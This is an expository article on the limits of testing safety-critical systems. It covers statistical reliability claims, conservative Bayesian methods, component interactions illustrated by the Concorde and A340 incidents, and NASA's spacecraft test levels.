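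Reliability claims are easier to test for reactor protection, because demands are rare and the required reliability is lower. The software in the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, originally had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. The tests available when the station was licensed did not represent real demands, and the experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported only 10⁻³. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the wider plant and found that 10⁻³ was sufficient. Littlewood reports that a later statistical test was on the scale needed for 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴, about 46,000 failure-free demands.

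Testing can support stronger claims for small programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test setup at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A claim of one failure in a million demands, at 99% confidence, requires 4.61 million tests, which 32 such cores could finish in under eight minutes. Most of that time went on the oracle, which checks the outputs, since the software alone could process about a million cases a second. Ashmore concedes that a similar claim about failures per hour of a real-time system would require 4.61 million hours of testing, which is barely plausible.

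### Service history as evidence

A system that is already in use may have accumulated more hours than any test could. Suppliers sometimes argue on this basis that a component is "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical example. A company wants to use an existing operating system for a critical function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. It needs to show fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. At 95% confidence, 30 million failure-free hours would be enough, so on the numbers alone the company has more than three times the hours it needs.

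Ladkin and Littlewood accept the arithmetic but think its conditions rarely hold. One condition is that the software's future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as its past ones. They give the example of a program that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in the new application, the program will fail there, even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise identical.

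The records must also contain every failure, including any that another fault concealed. Successive runs must be independent, but one can influence the next. For example, part of the Linux kernel's memory keeps its old contents when the computer restarts, because the kernel uses them to generate random numbers. Programs can also have hidden dependencies. The developer of one moderately critical program assured assessors that it did not rely on satellite navigation signals, but the program soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

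These conditions are easiest to meet for simple functions that return to a known starting state after each use, as many reactor protection systems do. An operating system that runs for months and never receives exactly the same sequence of inputs twice is among the hardest cases. A hundred million logged hours are reassuring about the software's past use, but they do not establish a failure rate for a new use.

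### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods can combine test results with other evidence, but they normally require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend such a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as a 90% probability that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The assessor then finds the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. If that conclusion is acceptable, the assessor does not need to defend a more detailed prior.

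Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived a general solution for predicting future failure-free demands from past successes and failures. In one of their examples, the assessor wants 99% probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. They then dropped the prior's exact shape, which nobody had justified, and kept only how much probability it placed below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The number of demands needed rose by some 42,000, to about 47,000.

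The method can be severe after a failure if the assessor believes only that the failure probability is probably tiny. The least favourable prior then treats "tiny" as zero, so the software is probably perfect and otherwise might be arbitrarily bad. A single failure rules out perfection and leaves only the bad possibilities, so no number of later successes will restore confidence. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Salako and Muhammad also recall a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that restarting the count after a repair is less cautious than keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing. With the uniform prior, the more cautious approach raises the total from 4,602 demands to 9,229.

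Poor records can make the result too optimistic even when the assessor tries to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. If the log records one failure without its type, confidence may appear recoverable after a moderate number of further successes in an analysis that ignores types. When they took the types into account, confidence could not be restored under the weakest set of beliefs. Under a stronger set, restoring it took about 10¹³ further successes in one example, a thousand times as many as in the simpler analysis.

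The test results may also not be independent. Salako and Zhao showed in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that if the assessor allows for correlated results, conservative confidence in the software can rise at first, peak and then fall towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. This is because a very long run without failures may mean that the software is very reliable, or that it has stayed in easy conditions where one success tends to follow another. A conservative assessor with little other evidence has to take the second possibility seriously.

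The method can also estimate how much service history from different conditions should count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a self-driving car that has operated in winter and now has to operate in summer. In its numerical example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted as about 120 summer ones. Additional winter evidence added less and less. This is a reasonable compromise between counting the old record in full and discarding it, but somebody still has to justify the 90%.

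### A channel that may be perfect

A system's design can also reduce the testing needed. Suppose that a complex software channel, A, and a much simpler backup, B, can each shut down a reactor. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, a cautious assessor can assume that it fails whenever A does. If A's failures are independent of whether B is perfect, the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood's example uses 10⁻⁴ for A's failure and 10⁻² for B's imperfection, which gives 10⁻⁶. Demonstrating 10⁻⁶ directly at 99% confidence would take 4.6 million demands, while demonstrating 10⁻⁴ for A takes 46,000.

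This kind of independence is easier to believe than independence between the failures of two programs. Whether B contains a fault does not change from one demand to the next, so a hard demand cannot make B's imperfection more likely. The assessor's uncertainty about the two channels may still be linked, for example if the same people wrote the requirements for both. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for this link and still obtain a conservative bound from only three estimates. The paper also extends the analysis to a backup that acts when it should not, and to aircraft systems in which a simple monitor checks a complex channel.

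The argument works only if B is simple enough that someone can justify 99% confidence that it is perfect, most likely through mathematical proof. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later adapted the argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

### Why airliner software can have a good record

One hypothetical flight control program has no faults that could cause an accident, and another causes an accident once in every 100,000 flights. An airliner might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, and the faulty program would have a 99% chance of completing them all without an accident. Over the more than 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 family had made by 2014, the faulty program would have caused about 620 accidents and the good one none. Engineers can therefore build extremely reliable software without being able to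 show by testing beforehand that it is reliable. Littlewood distinguishes the levels of reliability that engineers can achieve from those they can evaluate before deployment.

That does not explain why anyone was justified in letting passengers on board. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that the checks required by standards such as DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, give certifiers confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. Let p be the probability that it has no such faults, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The probability of n flights without failure is then p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ. This never falls below p, however large n becomes, because software without such faults will not fail no matter how many flights it makes.

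Test flights and early service deal with the possibility that the software does have faults. Certifiers first need confidence in perhaps six months of flights by a small fleet, rather than in the whole life of the aircraft. If those flights pass without failure, certifiers have more evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping".

The assessor's initial belief greatly affects these probabilities. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software is fault-free and makes the least favourable assumption about q. After any number of clean flights, the probability of completing the same number again without failure is at least 97%, and the probability of completing ten times as many is at least 92%. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, which assumes no such belief, the figures are 50% and 9%.

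Rushby and colleagues offer this as an explanation of how certification already works and propose experiments to check it. In one, they would ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail. The weakest part of the theory is the value of p. Littlewood had earlier objected that good development practice is necessary for such high reliability, but that no evidence shows it is sufficient. DO-178B sets no numerical limit on software errors, because its authors concluded that no available method could support one.

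The belief that the software is fault-free must cover its requirements as well as its code. If the software causes an accident, there are no longer grounds for that belief or for the prediction about the next six months that rests on it. Service experience takes a long time to make up for the loss. Even if none of the A320's 62 million flights had involved a catastrophic software failure, that record alone would put the 95% upper limit on the probability of such a failure at about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight.

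## Why tested parts do not make a tested system

A test result holds for the conditions of the test, and connecting a part to other parts changes those conditions. If the designers have not limited what a connection can change, engineers cannot tell which earlier results still hold, so they have to test again at each level of assembly.

This argument holds only if the designers have set no limits on how the parts can affect one another. If they can guarantee that adding an autopilot will not slow the navigation program, that program's timing tests remain valid. How much retesting a project needs therefore depends on how its parts can interact. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, attributes failures in component-based systems mostly to unintended or incorrect interactions.

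### Composability and compositionality

The compositional strategy requires composability, which means that components keep their properties when connected, and compositionality, which means that the system's properties follow from those of its components. *Turning Compositionality into Composability* (Andersson, 2016) applies "composable" to the system instead of the component, with much the same meaning. A system can have either property without the other, as two programs on a space capsule show.

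Suppose the altitude program needs up to 30 milliseconds of processor time to produce an answer, and the parachute program needs up to 40. Engineers put both on one computer, which takes requests in order of arrival and finishes each before starting the next. Each program has only one request pending at a time. On its own computer, the altitude program always answered within 30 milliseconds. Now it may have to wait for the parachute program, so that limit no longer holds, and the program is not composable in this respect. But engineers can still easily derive the system's timing by adding the two programs' maximum times, which shows that neither will take more than 70 milliseconds to answer.

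Now suppose each program has its own computer. The altitude program writes a new altitude every 100 milliseconds, and the parachute program reads the latest one every 100 milliseconds. Both keep to their schedules when connected, so both are composable. However, the parachute program needs an altitude less than 50 milliseconds old, and nobody can derive from the specifications whether it will get one, because neither fixes the delay between writing and reading. If the delay depends on when each computer started, about half of all starts will meet this requirement, so an engineer who sees the capsule pass on one start learns little about the next.

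Testing parts separately is useful for the whole system only if the tested properties still hold after integration. Similarly, if properties are not composable, the results of analysing them probably aren't either, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

### Interfaces, shared resources and the plant

Some interactions pass through interfaces that the designers have declared, such as a data link. These are the easiest to find, but they can still cause trouble. Rushby describes a component that sends data to another and waits for an acknowledgement, which seems to make the link more reliable. If the receiver fails, however, the sender may wait forever, so the first failure causes a second. A test with two working components would not reveal this. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Controlling interactions between components* warns more generally that components can each meet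 their requirements and still interact unsafely.

Components can also interact through shared resources, even if they exchange no data. A program that runs too long delays the others on its processor, and a faulty one may overwrite their memory. According to Rushby, almost every component in most systems can indirectly affect every other. Partitioning is the usual remedy for software.

Parts can also interact, less obviously, through the plant, the physical thing that the computers control. Suppose the heater in the capsule's cabin runs whenever the temperature is below 21°C, and the cooler runs whenever it is above 20°C. Each works correctly alone, but between 20 and 21°C they work against each other, although no wire connects them. On an aircraft, a program that moves fuel between tanks shifts the centre of gravity, which changes how the aircraft responds to the autopilot. A simulator can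 reveal such effects only if somebody has included them in its model. Rushby calls these interactions overlooked, as opposed to unintended, and gives the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as an example.

### Concorde's tyres

Failures create ways for parts to affect each other that do not exist in normal operation. Rushby illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde. Its tyres normally affected the rest of the aircraft through contact with the runway and through the heat they gave off after the landing gear retracted. Engineers could specify the tyres' strength and durability on that basis. No interface linked the tyres to the fuel tanks in the wings, but fragments of a disintegrating tyre could pierce a tank.

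On 25 July 2000, a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another aircraft. The strip cut a tyre, and a fuel tank ruptured and caught fire. All 109 people on board and four on the ground died. The tank failed in a stranger way than Rushby's summary suggests. According to BEA's *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse (95)* (2022), the report of the French accident investigation bureau, a 4.5 kg piece of tyre probably struck the tank without piercing it. The blow displaced the fuel inside, which pushed out a nearby section of the tank's thin skin, about 32 cm square. This could happen because the tank was almost full. A free fuel surface near the point of impact would have weakened the effect.

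The tyres had met their own standard, but the FAA's *Air France Flight 4590, F-BTSC* explains that this standard did not cover damage from metal on the runway. Certification also did not require any study of how a tyre would break up or how heavy the pieces would be. BEA (2022) concluded that the accident had confirmed "the inadequacy of the tests in the context of certification".

Rushby uses Concorde to argue that certifiers have to examine the tyres as part of the aircraft, but they had already done so. Concorde's rules required protection for equipment around the landing gear if a tyre burst, and the authorities checked compliance in 1973 and raised no problems. In 1979, a tyre and wheel failed on takeoff from Washington, and the debris made small holes in three tanks. A piece of rubber caused one of the holes. BEA reports that after trials in 1980, engineers decided that the underside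 of the wing needed no extra protection. They concentrated on the tyres and wheels instead, and tyre failures on takeoff fell from 5.4 per 10,000 flights in 1976–1981 to 0.6 in 1995–2000. The FAA classes the belief that this had dealt with the danger as a flawed assumption.

Concordes had made about 84,000 flights by the time of the accident, and none of the recorded tyre failures had ruptured a tank in this way. By the 3/T rule, that record could only have supported a 95% upper limit of about one such rupture in 28,000 flights. After the accident, engineers fired pieces of tyre at test tanks but could not reproduce the rupture. Their equipment could launch a 4.8 kg piece at 106 metres per second, while BEA estimated that the real piece had been travelling at about 140, so the test shots had only about 60% of the energy.

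### The A340's fuel computers

The A340 emergency of February 2005 involved only components with declared interfaces. The aircraft still had more than 25,000 kg of fuel on board when it diverted to Amsterdam, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2005), although Rushby's slide describes it as critically low on fuel. The fuel was in the wrong tanks because the computers that were supposed to keep topping up the tanks feeding the engines stopped doing so about three hours into the flight. Nearly eight hours later, one of those tanks ran dry.

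Barnett (2007), in *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL*, explains why control stayed with a fuel computer that had lost its outputs, and why no backup warning reached the crew:

- An earlier fault may already have lowered the second computer's health rating, which would have kept it from taking over.
- A checking processor should have shut down the first computer when no low-fuel warning went out. Errors in the software prevented this.
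- Separate equipment could generate a backup low-fuel signal, but the flight warning computer discarded it unless both fuel computers had failed.

Most of these rules seem reasonable individually. For example, a designer might well want to suppress a cruder backup signal while the main system is working. But "working" meant different things in different parts of the system. The warning computer discarded the backup signal because the second fuel computer met its standard for working, even though that fuel computer was apparently not healthy enough to take control.

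Airbus UK designed the fuel system and Airbus France designed the warning system, and the two offices coordinated through specifications and meetings. Barnett does not list this division of work as a cause, so it is at most a plausible contributor. But EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2006-0287* (2006) covers corrective modifications to both the fuel control system and the flight warning computer.

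Testing the parts afterwards did not expose the problem. Both fuel computers passed their acceptance, vibration and environmental tests. Engineers then installed them in a development aircraft for 38 flights, and the emergency did not recur. On one flight a fuel computer lost its outputs, but the other took over correctly. Thirty-eight flights are not many, since a fault that appeared on one flight in 13 would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of them.

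On a test bench, the fuel system's manufacturer got a computer with failed outputs to stay in control only by giving the second computer a low health rating and then disabling outputs on the first. Barnett presents this as the probable explanation, because investigators never established what the two computers' health ratings were during the flight.

### How the number of cases grows

Any two or three components might interact, and any combination of components might have failed. The table shows how quickly the numbers of possible pairs, triples and failure combinations grow with the number of components.

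| Components | Pairs | Triples | Combinations of working and failed components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |

A system of 20 components has 190 pairs, which is few enough to test, but it has about a million combinations of working and failed components, which would take about 120 years to test at one an hour. If each component can fail in two ways, by stopping or by giving wrong answers, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. These figures do not account for differences in timing, or for conditions such as how full a tank is.

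Testers can ignore most combinations of failures if failures are rare and independent. Suppose each of the 20 components has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight. Five or more will then fail together on about one flight in 65 billion, which is rare enough to neglect even if the target is one catastrophe in a billion flights. Four or more will fail together on about one flight in 200 million, which is too often to neglect. That leaves 6,196 combinations with four or fewer failures to test, out of about a million.

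Neither aircraft fits those assumptions. Fuel computers on the airline's A340-600s reported faults on an average of 39% of flights in the three months or so before the emergency, and many of these reports came from a known disagreement between processors. On Concorde the failures were not independent, because the tyre damaged the tank and the burning fuel disabled the engines. Rushby calls this a domino effect and argues that designers have to show that a failure in one component cannot cause a worse one in another. Otherwise, the number of cases to analyse grows exponentially.

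### Changes and late tests

Changing a component puts some of the earlier test results in doubt. In a system of 20 components, each one belongs to 19 pairs and 171 triples. If each component can be either working or failed, the system has about a million combinations of states, and the changed component is part of all of them. Even a change that matters only when the component is working affects half of these combinations, or about 524,000.

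Earlier test results for the unchanged components may not hold either. If a new version of the parachute program needs 60 milliseconds instead of 40, the altitude program's longest response time rises from 70 to 90 milliseconds, even though nobody has changed the altitude program. An engineer who knows how the computer schedules its work can work out the new time by addition, but one who doesn't has to rerun the timing tests and hope that they include the worst case. In practice, engineers repeat only the tests that they think a change could affect, which is sound only if they know how the parts interact.

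Early tests cannot reveal every interaction because some parts are missing. Engineers replace them with simulators or simple stand-ins, which reproduce only the behaviour their makers thought of. If engineers had built a stand-in for Concorde's wing to check the tyre's normal loads, it would have had no fuel in it. Later tests use the real parts, so they can reveal interactions that nobody predicted.

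But in late tests, on a complete aircraft, engineers find it harder to force a particular internal failure, and some failures are too dangerous to cause deliberately. The development aircraft contained the real fuel computers and all their connections, yet 38 flights never produced the combination that engineers could set up on a bench. Early and late tests therefore sample different interactions, so neither can replace the other.

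### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow classified systems by interactive complexity and coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both features will sooner or later have a serious accident, however carefully people run it. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add interactions of their own.

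The two aircraft show why coupling matters. The A340's interactions were obscure, but the fuel took hours to run down. When a second engine began to fail, the crew restored it by opening valves between the tanks. According to BEA, all the events that led to the Concorde catastrophe occurred within about three seconds.

The main criticism of Perrow's theory is that it gives no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. People can easily call a system complex and tightly coupled just because it has had an accident, which makes the theory hard to test. Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, argued that it explains only a small class of accidents, and that ordinary management failures account for many of the rest. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control also found organisations that ran hazardous, tightly coupled operations with very good safety records.

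These are good reasons to doubt that such accidents are inevitable, but the two features still help describe a design. Rushby suggests that too much of either would show up as excessively complicated assumptions and guarantees between components. Engineers could at least examine those before an accident, though Rushby doesn't say at what point they become too complicated.

### Testing as the fallback

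A project that has not controlled the interactions between its parts naturally falls back on repeated testing, because a test of the assembled system may expose an effect that a calculation would have left out. *Model-Based Compositional Reasoning for Complex Systems of Systems (SoS)* (Aiello, Rodes and colleagues, 2016) concludes that testing cannot adequately cover systems made up of other systems, and recommends compositional analysis instead. It adds that this works only if the components deliver what they guarantee and the stated assumptions are comprehensive. For Concorde, those assumptions would have had to include the size and speed of tyre fragments and the effect of an impact on a full fuel tank.

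The case for repeated testing is therefore that each new level of assembly allows more interactions to be tested. Random tests of the finished system can also put an upper limit on how often it fails in a given use, though test time restricts how low a limit they can establish. But the tests do not limit which interactions are possible or how much harm an untested one could do.

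## How NASA tests at each level of assembly

NASA tests robotic spacecraft at three main levels of assembly. A component is a self-contained device such as a battery, a motor or a box of electronics. A subsystem is a set of components that performs one function, such as supplying power, and NASA treats a large science instrument as a subsystem. The payload is the complete spacecraft that the rocket carries. Engineers often screen smaller parts before building a component, and later test the finished spacecraft with the ground system that will control it.

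NASA's *Payload Test Requirements* (2023) sets out a basic test programme for the whole agency in 63 requirements. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021) gives more detailed guidance on test conditions. Goddard, which develops science satellites in Maryland, extended this standard for a year in April 2026. Projects can adapt both documents to their own missions.

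An imaginary satellite shows how the tests fit together. It weighs 900 kg and will carry a telescope in Earth orbit for three years. One of its components is a 20 kg flight computer.

### Qualification, acceptance and protoflight testing

Qualification tests check a design by exposing hardware to harsher conditions than it is expected to meet in flight. Acceptance tests check a single copy of a proven design for manufacturing defects, usually under the harshest conditions engineers expect in flight. A project that needs several copies can qualify a prototype that will never fly, then give each flight copy the milder acceptance tests.

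NASA typically builds only one copy of a science spacecraft, so it has to qualify the design on the hardware it launches. This approach, called protoflight testing, combines the harsher levels of a qualification test with the shorter durations of an acceptance test. The table gives Goddard's main test levels.

| Test | Prototype | Protoflight | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady load on the structure | 1.25 × limit, 1 minute | 1.25 × limit, 30 seconds | limit, 30 seconds |
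| Noise | limit + 3 dB, 2 minutes | limit + 3 dB, 1 minute | limit, 1 minute |
| Random vibration, each axis | limit + 3 dB, 2 minutes | limit + 3 dB, 1 minute | limit, 1 minute |
| Simulated shock, each axis | 1.4 × limit, twice | 1.4 × limit, once | limit, once |
| Temperature in vacuum | 10°C beyond predictions | 10°C beyond predictions | 5°C beyond predictions |

The "limit" is a statistical estimate of the highest level expected in flight. For structural loads, it is the load that about one launch in 44 would exceed for a robotic mission, or about one in 770 for a crewed mission. Both estimates have a confidence level of 50%, so they are roughly as likely to be too low as too high. Test margins allow for some of this uncertainty. An extra 3 decibels (dB) doubles the power of a noise or vibration, which raises its amplitude by about 41%.

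Protoflight testing saves NASA from building a second spacecraft, but it uses up some of the life of the one that flies. It also cannot show how long the hardware will last. If a project has to demonstrate that, Goddard calls for a prototype and at least four times as much vibration as the flight hardware will experience.

### Testing the flight computer

Engineers first run a comprehensive performance test on the computer, covering all its operating modes and backup circuits. The results give them a baseline for comparison after later tests. They also check its electrical signals before connecting it to anything else, because a wiring mistake could damage the other hardware.

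For the vibration test, they bolt the computer to a shaker and vibrate it for one minute along each of three perpendicular axes. Ideally, they base the vibration level on measurements from where the computer will sit in the spacecraft. If they have no information about the vibration there, they can use a general specification from NASA Goddard Space Flight Center. For a component of up to 22.7 kg, it gives an average (root-mean-square) acceleration of 14.1 g for a protoflight test and 10.0 g for an acceptance test. The specification is milder for heavier components. At 45.4 kg, the vibration has half the power over most of its frequency range.

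Goddard also sets a minimum test level of 6.8 g for components of up to 45.4 kg, even if the launch is expected to be gentler. This is meant to expose bad solder joints, loose fasteners and badly mounted parts. A component that will fly on soft mounts may therefore need an additional test while bolted rigidly to the shaker, because a test on the soft mounts might be too gentle to reveal poor workmanship.

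Engineers then put the computer in a vacuum chamber and cycle it between hot and cold. The pressure is usually less than a seventy-millionth of normal atmospheric pressure, which makes heat transfer through the remaining air negligible. Protoflight hardware must work at least 10°C beyond the expected temperature extremes. NASA divides this margin into 5°C for errors in the temperature prediction and 5°C for the test itself. The engineers also monitor the computer as the temperature changes and check that it starts after sitting switched off in extreme heat or cold.

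In electromagnetic tests, engineers measure the unwanted signals that the computer sends through the air and along its cables, then expose it to interference and check that it still works. Safety-critical circuits need a margin of at least 6 dB (about a factor of two in voltage). For devices that fire explosives electrically, the margin is 20 dB (a factor of ten in current) below the steady current known not to set them off.

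### Testing the telescope

The telescope counts as a subsystem. Engineers load its structure to 1.25 times the limit load, then check that it has not bent permanently and that its parts are still aligned. Goddard prefers to test strength at the lowest practicable level of assembly, so that a structural failure does not damage expensive hardware nearby.

They also measure the frequencies at which the telescope naturally vibrates, if those frequencies matter during launch. This test, called a modal survey, checks the computer model that engineers use to predict launch loads. The predicted and measured frequencies must agree to within 5%.

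Suppose the telescope has a protective cover that opens in orbit. Engineers open it under normal conditions, then with more driving energy and with less. In the low-energy test, they might combine weak springs with high friction and stiff cables. For a mechanism that moves repeatedly, such as a rotating filter wheel, they run a separate copy for at least twice the planned number of movements. They then take it apart to look for wear, because a worn mechanism may finish the test and still be unfit for the mission.

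The telescope also needs a thermal balance test. Engineers use a thermal vacuum test to force hardware to extreme temperatures and see if it works, but in a thermal balance test they reproduce the heating and cooling it should receive in space and measure the resulting temperatures. They then correct their thermal model to match.

### Testing the complete spacecraft

Once engineers have assembled the satellite, they expose it to simulated launch noise at 138 dB or more. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center prefers a chamber with sound-reflecting walls. Banks of loudspeakers can produce an uneven sound field that overtests some areas and undertests others, even when the control microphones give acceptable readings. Random vibration testing is mandatory for a complete spacecraft below 454 kg. For the 900 kg satellite, the project would decide whether this test is useful.

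Another test applies smooth vibration to the base of the satellite, with the frequency rising gradually, typically from 5 to 50 hertz. At Goddard's standard rate, this takes about 50 seconds per axis. If the satellite begins to resonate, engineers reduce the vibration near the resonant frequency to keep the load below 1.25 times the flight limit. They need a good model of the launch, or they could reduce the vibration too much and miss a weakness.

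For shock tests, engineers use the spacecraft's own firing circuits to fire the actual devices that release the solar panels and other moving parts. They do this twice because devices of the same type do not always produce the same shock.

The whole satellite then undergoes thermal vacuum and thermal balance tests. Engineers can operate everything together, but they can no longer take every component to its own temperature limit, because the most delicate hardware restricts how hot or cold they can make the rest. A flight computer that missed its component test might never reach its full test temperature, so Goddard normally tests at both levels. It lets some projects skip a level, but points out that they may then find problems late in the schedule.

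### Failure-free hours and repeated tests

NASA Goddard Space Flight Center recommends that all flight electronics run for at least 1,000 hours before launch. If the satellite has a main and a backup computer, each needs its own 1,000 hours. The last 350 hours should be free of failures, with at least 200 of them in vacuum. These 350 hours should include 100 at the hot test temperature and 100 at the cold one. A major hardware change invalidates any earlier demonstration of failure-free operation.

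This is weak evidence about a three-year mission, which lasts about 26,300 hours. By the 3/T rule, 350 failure-free hours support a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 117 hours. Even 1,000 failure-free hours would only lower this to one in 333. The requirement makes more sense as a way to find hidden defects, which often cause failures early in a product's life. Confidence that the satellite will last three years has to come mainly from its design margins, tests of individual parts and experience with similar hardware.

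When hardware fails a test, engineers correct the problem and repeat the test as far as necessary. If the correction casts doubt on earlier test results, they repeat those tests too. For example, if they replace a capacitor in the flight computer after its vibration test, they must at least vibrate the computer again at the workmanship level, along the axis that best shakes the repaired area. More extensive repairs may require all three axes. A fault in the computer may also affect its spare, since both have the same design.

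Goddard largely leaves each project to judge how much to retest after a change. This is easier to judge for a change to a capacitor than for one that affects the timing of other components.

### End-to-end testing and "test as you fly"

The final stage tests the satellite connected to its ground system. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) calls for this end-to-end test to use the final flight hardware and software. Engineers give the telescope's detector an input and follow the resulting data through the spacecraft to the ground. The agency-wide standard requires tests of the radio links and simulations of the mission. Operators rehearse normal procedures and emergencies, which tests the people and their instructions as well as the equipment.

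End-to-end tests can also catch polarity errors. If a sensor's output has the wrong sign, the control system may turn the satellite left when it should turn right, making the pointing error worse. The sensor and the motor could still each pass their own tests, so Goddard recommends checking the complete control loop and having an independent observer confirm the result.

These tests follow a broader rule, "test as you fly", under which tests should match the flight hardware, software, operations and environment as closely as possible, because any difference can hide a fault. However, Goddard acknowledges that "it is impossible to fully simulate the environment of space" on Earth. Large solar panels designed for weightlessness may be unable to unfold under their own weight. Gravity also affects the fluid in heat pipes, which carry heat around many spacecraft, so engineers have to keep the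 pipes level or tilt them so that gravity helps the fluid return.

Projects are expected to identify each way their tests differ from flight conditions, assess the risk and reduce it where they can. There are usually several differences, so Goddard brings together engineers from its different divisions to discuss them in one review. Accepting one difference does not cover any that the project discovers later.

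The August 2025 revision of Goddard's design rules describes them as guidance, and most of them use "should". Projects do not have to adopt them as requirements but are expected to explain departures at major reviews. Goddard's environmental standard, however, treats the same rules as institutional requirements and calls for a waiver when a project does not meet them. The agency-wide standard still uses "shall" for end-to-end tests, although NASA's technical authorities can approve exceptions. A Goddard project may therefore have more freedom under its centre's design rules than under its other requirements.

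### Software

NASA's main software rules are in a directive called NPR 7150.2. The 2022 edition, NPR 7150.2D, divides software into six classes. Class A, the highest, covers human spaceflight, Class B includes the flight software of robotic spacecraft, and Class F covers ordinary office and business systems. More of the directive's requirements apply to the higher classes.

The class of a piece of software does not determine whether it is safety-critical. For safety-critical components, the directive requires tests that achieve 100% MC/DC. It also limits the complexity of each such component, which makes full coverage easier to achieve. Projects must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check that it hasn't broken anything.

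NASA requires independent verification and validation of software on its highest-priority projects and on some others with a low tolerance for risk. The people who do this work have a separate management and budget from the developers. They examine the requirements, design and code as well as the test results, so they may catch a mistake that the developers built into both a program and its tests.

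Hardware and software schedules often conflict. NASA requires projects to plan to have fully qualified flight software by the end-to-end test, not by launch. Otherwise, engineers would have to test the finished spacecraft with software that will not fly. But developers commonly keep changing the software until shortly before launch, and sometimes afterwards. After each late change, the project must decide which integrated test results still apply.

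### Where NASA relies on analysis or inspection

NASA sometimes accepts a calculation instead of a test, but it usually requires a larger margin. A metal structure normally has to survive a test at 1.25 times the limit load. If the project skips this test, NASA Goddard Space Flight Center requires a calculation showing that the structure can take 2.0 times the limit load without bending permanently and 2.6 times without breaking. Calculation alone is not acceptable for beryllium, composite materials, or bonded and welded joints. Much of their strength can depend on how well they were made, which a calculation based on the design does not account for.

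Engineers have to calculate launch loads because they cannot shake the satellite and its rocket together as they will move in flight. They build a mathematical model of the satellite, correct it using the modal survey and join it to a model of the rocket. The combined model predicts the loads on the satellite and whether any part of it might hit the rocket's nose cone. If a spacecraft is too large for a thermal balance test, engineers can test its sections, correct a thermal model of each one and combine the models.

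Both methods are compositional. They work well here because engineers understand the physics of vibration and heat and can describe the connections between parts as forces and heat flows. This is much harder for software, where a small change in timing can completely alter the result.

NASA also uses inspection, but less than testing. Engineers examine critical welds for cracks before and after load tests, and NASA Goddard Space Flight Center lets them check the polarity of individual parts by either inspection or test. They have to use calculation for slow processes, such as the evaporation of a lubricant, because a realistic test could last as long as the mission.

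### The space station's multi-element tests

The International Space Station was too large to launch in one piece, so its builders could not test the finished station on the ground. NASA originally planned a "ship and shoot" approach, with little testing at the launch site beyond a check that each section had survived its journey. After engineers realised how complicated the connections between the sections were, the programme added a test campaign called the Multi-Element Integrated Test.

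*The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, by Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, describes how engineers placed sections of the station near one another and linked them to represent how they would join in orbit. Where engineers could not use the real hardware on both sides of a connection, they could substitute a high-fidelity emulator, a device built to behave as much like the missing section as possible. They could then send power and data through the connections and see how each side responded to the other.

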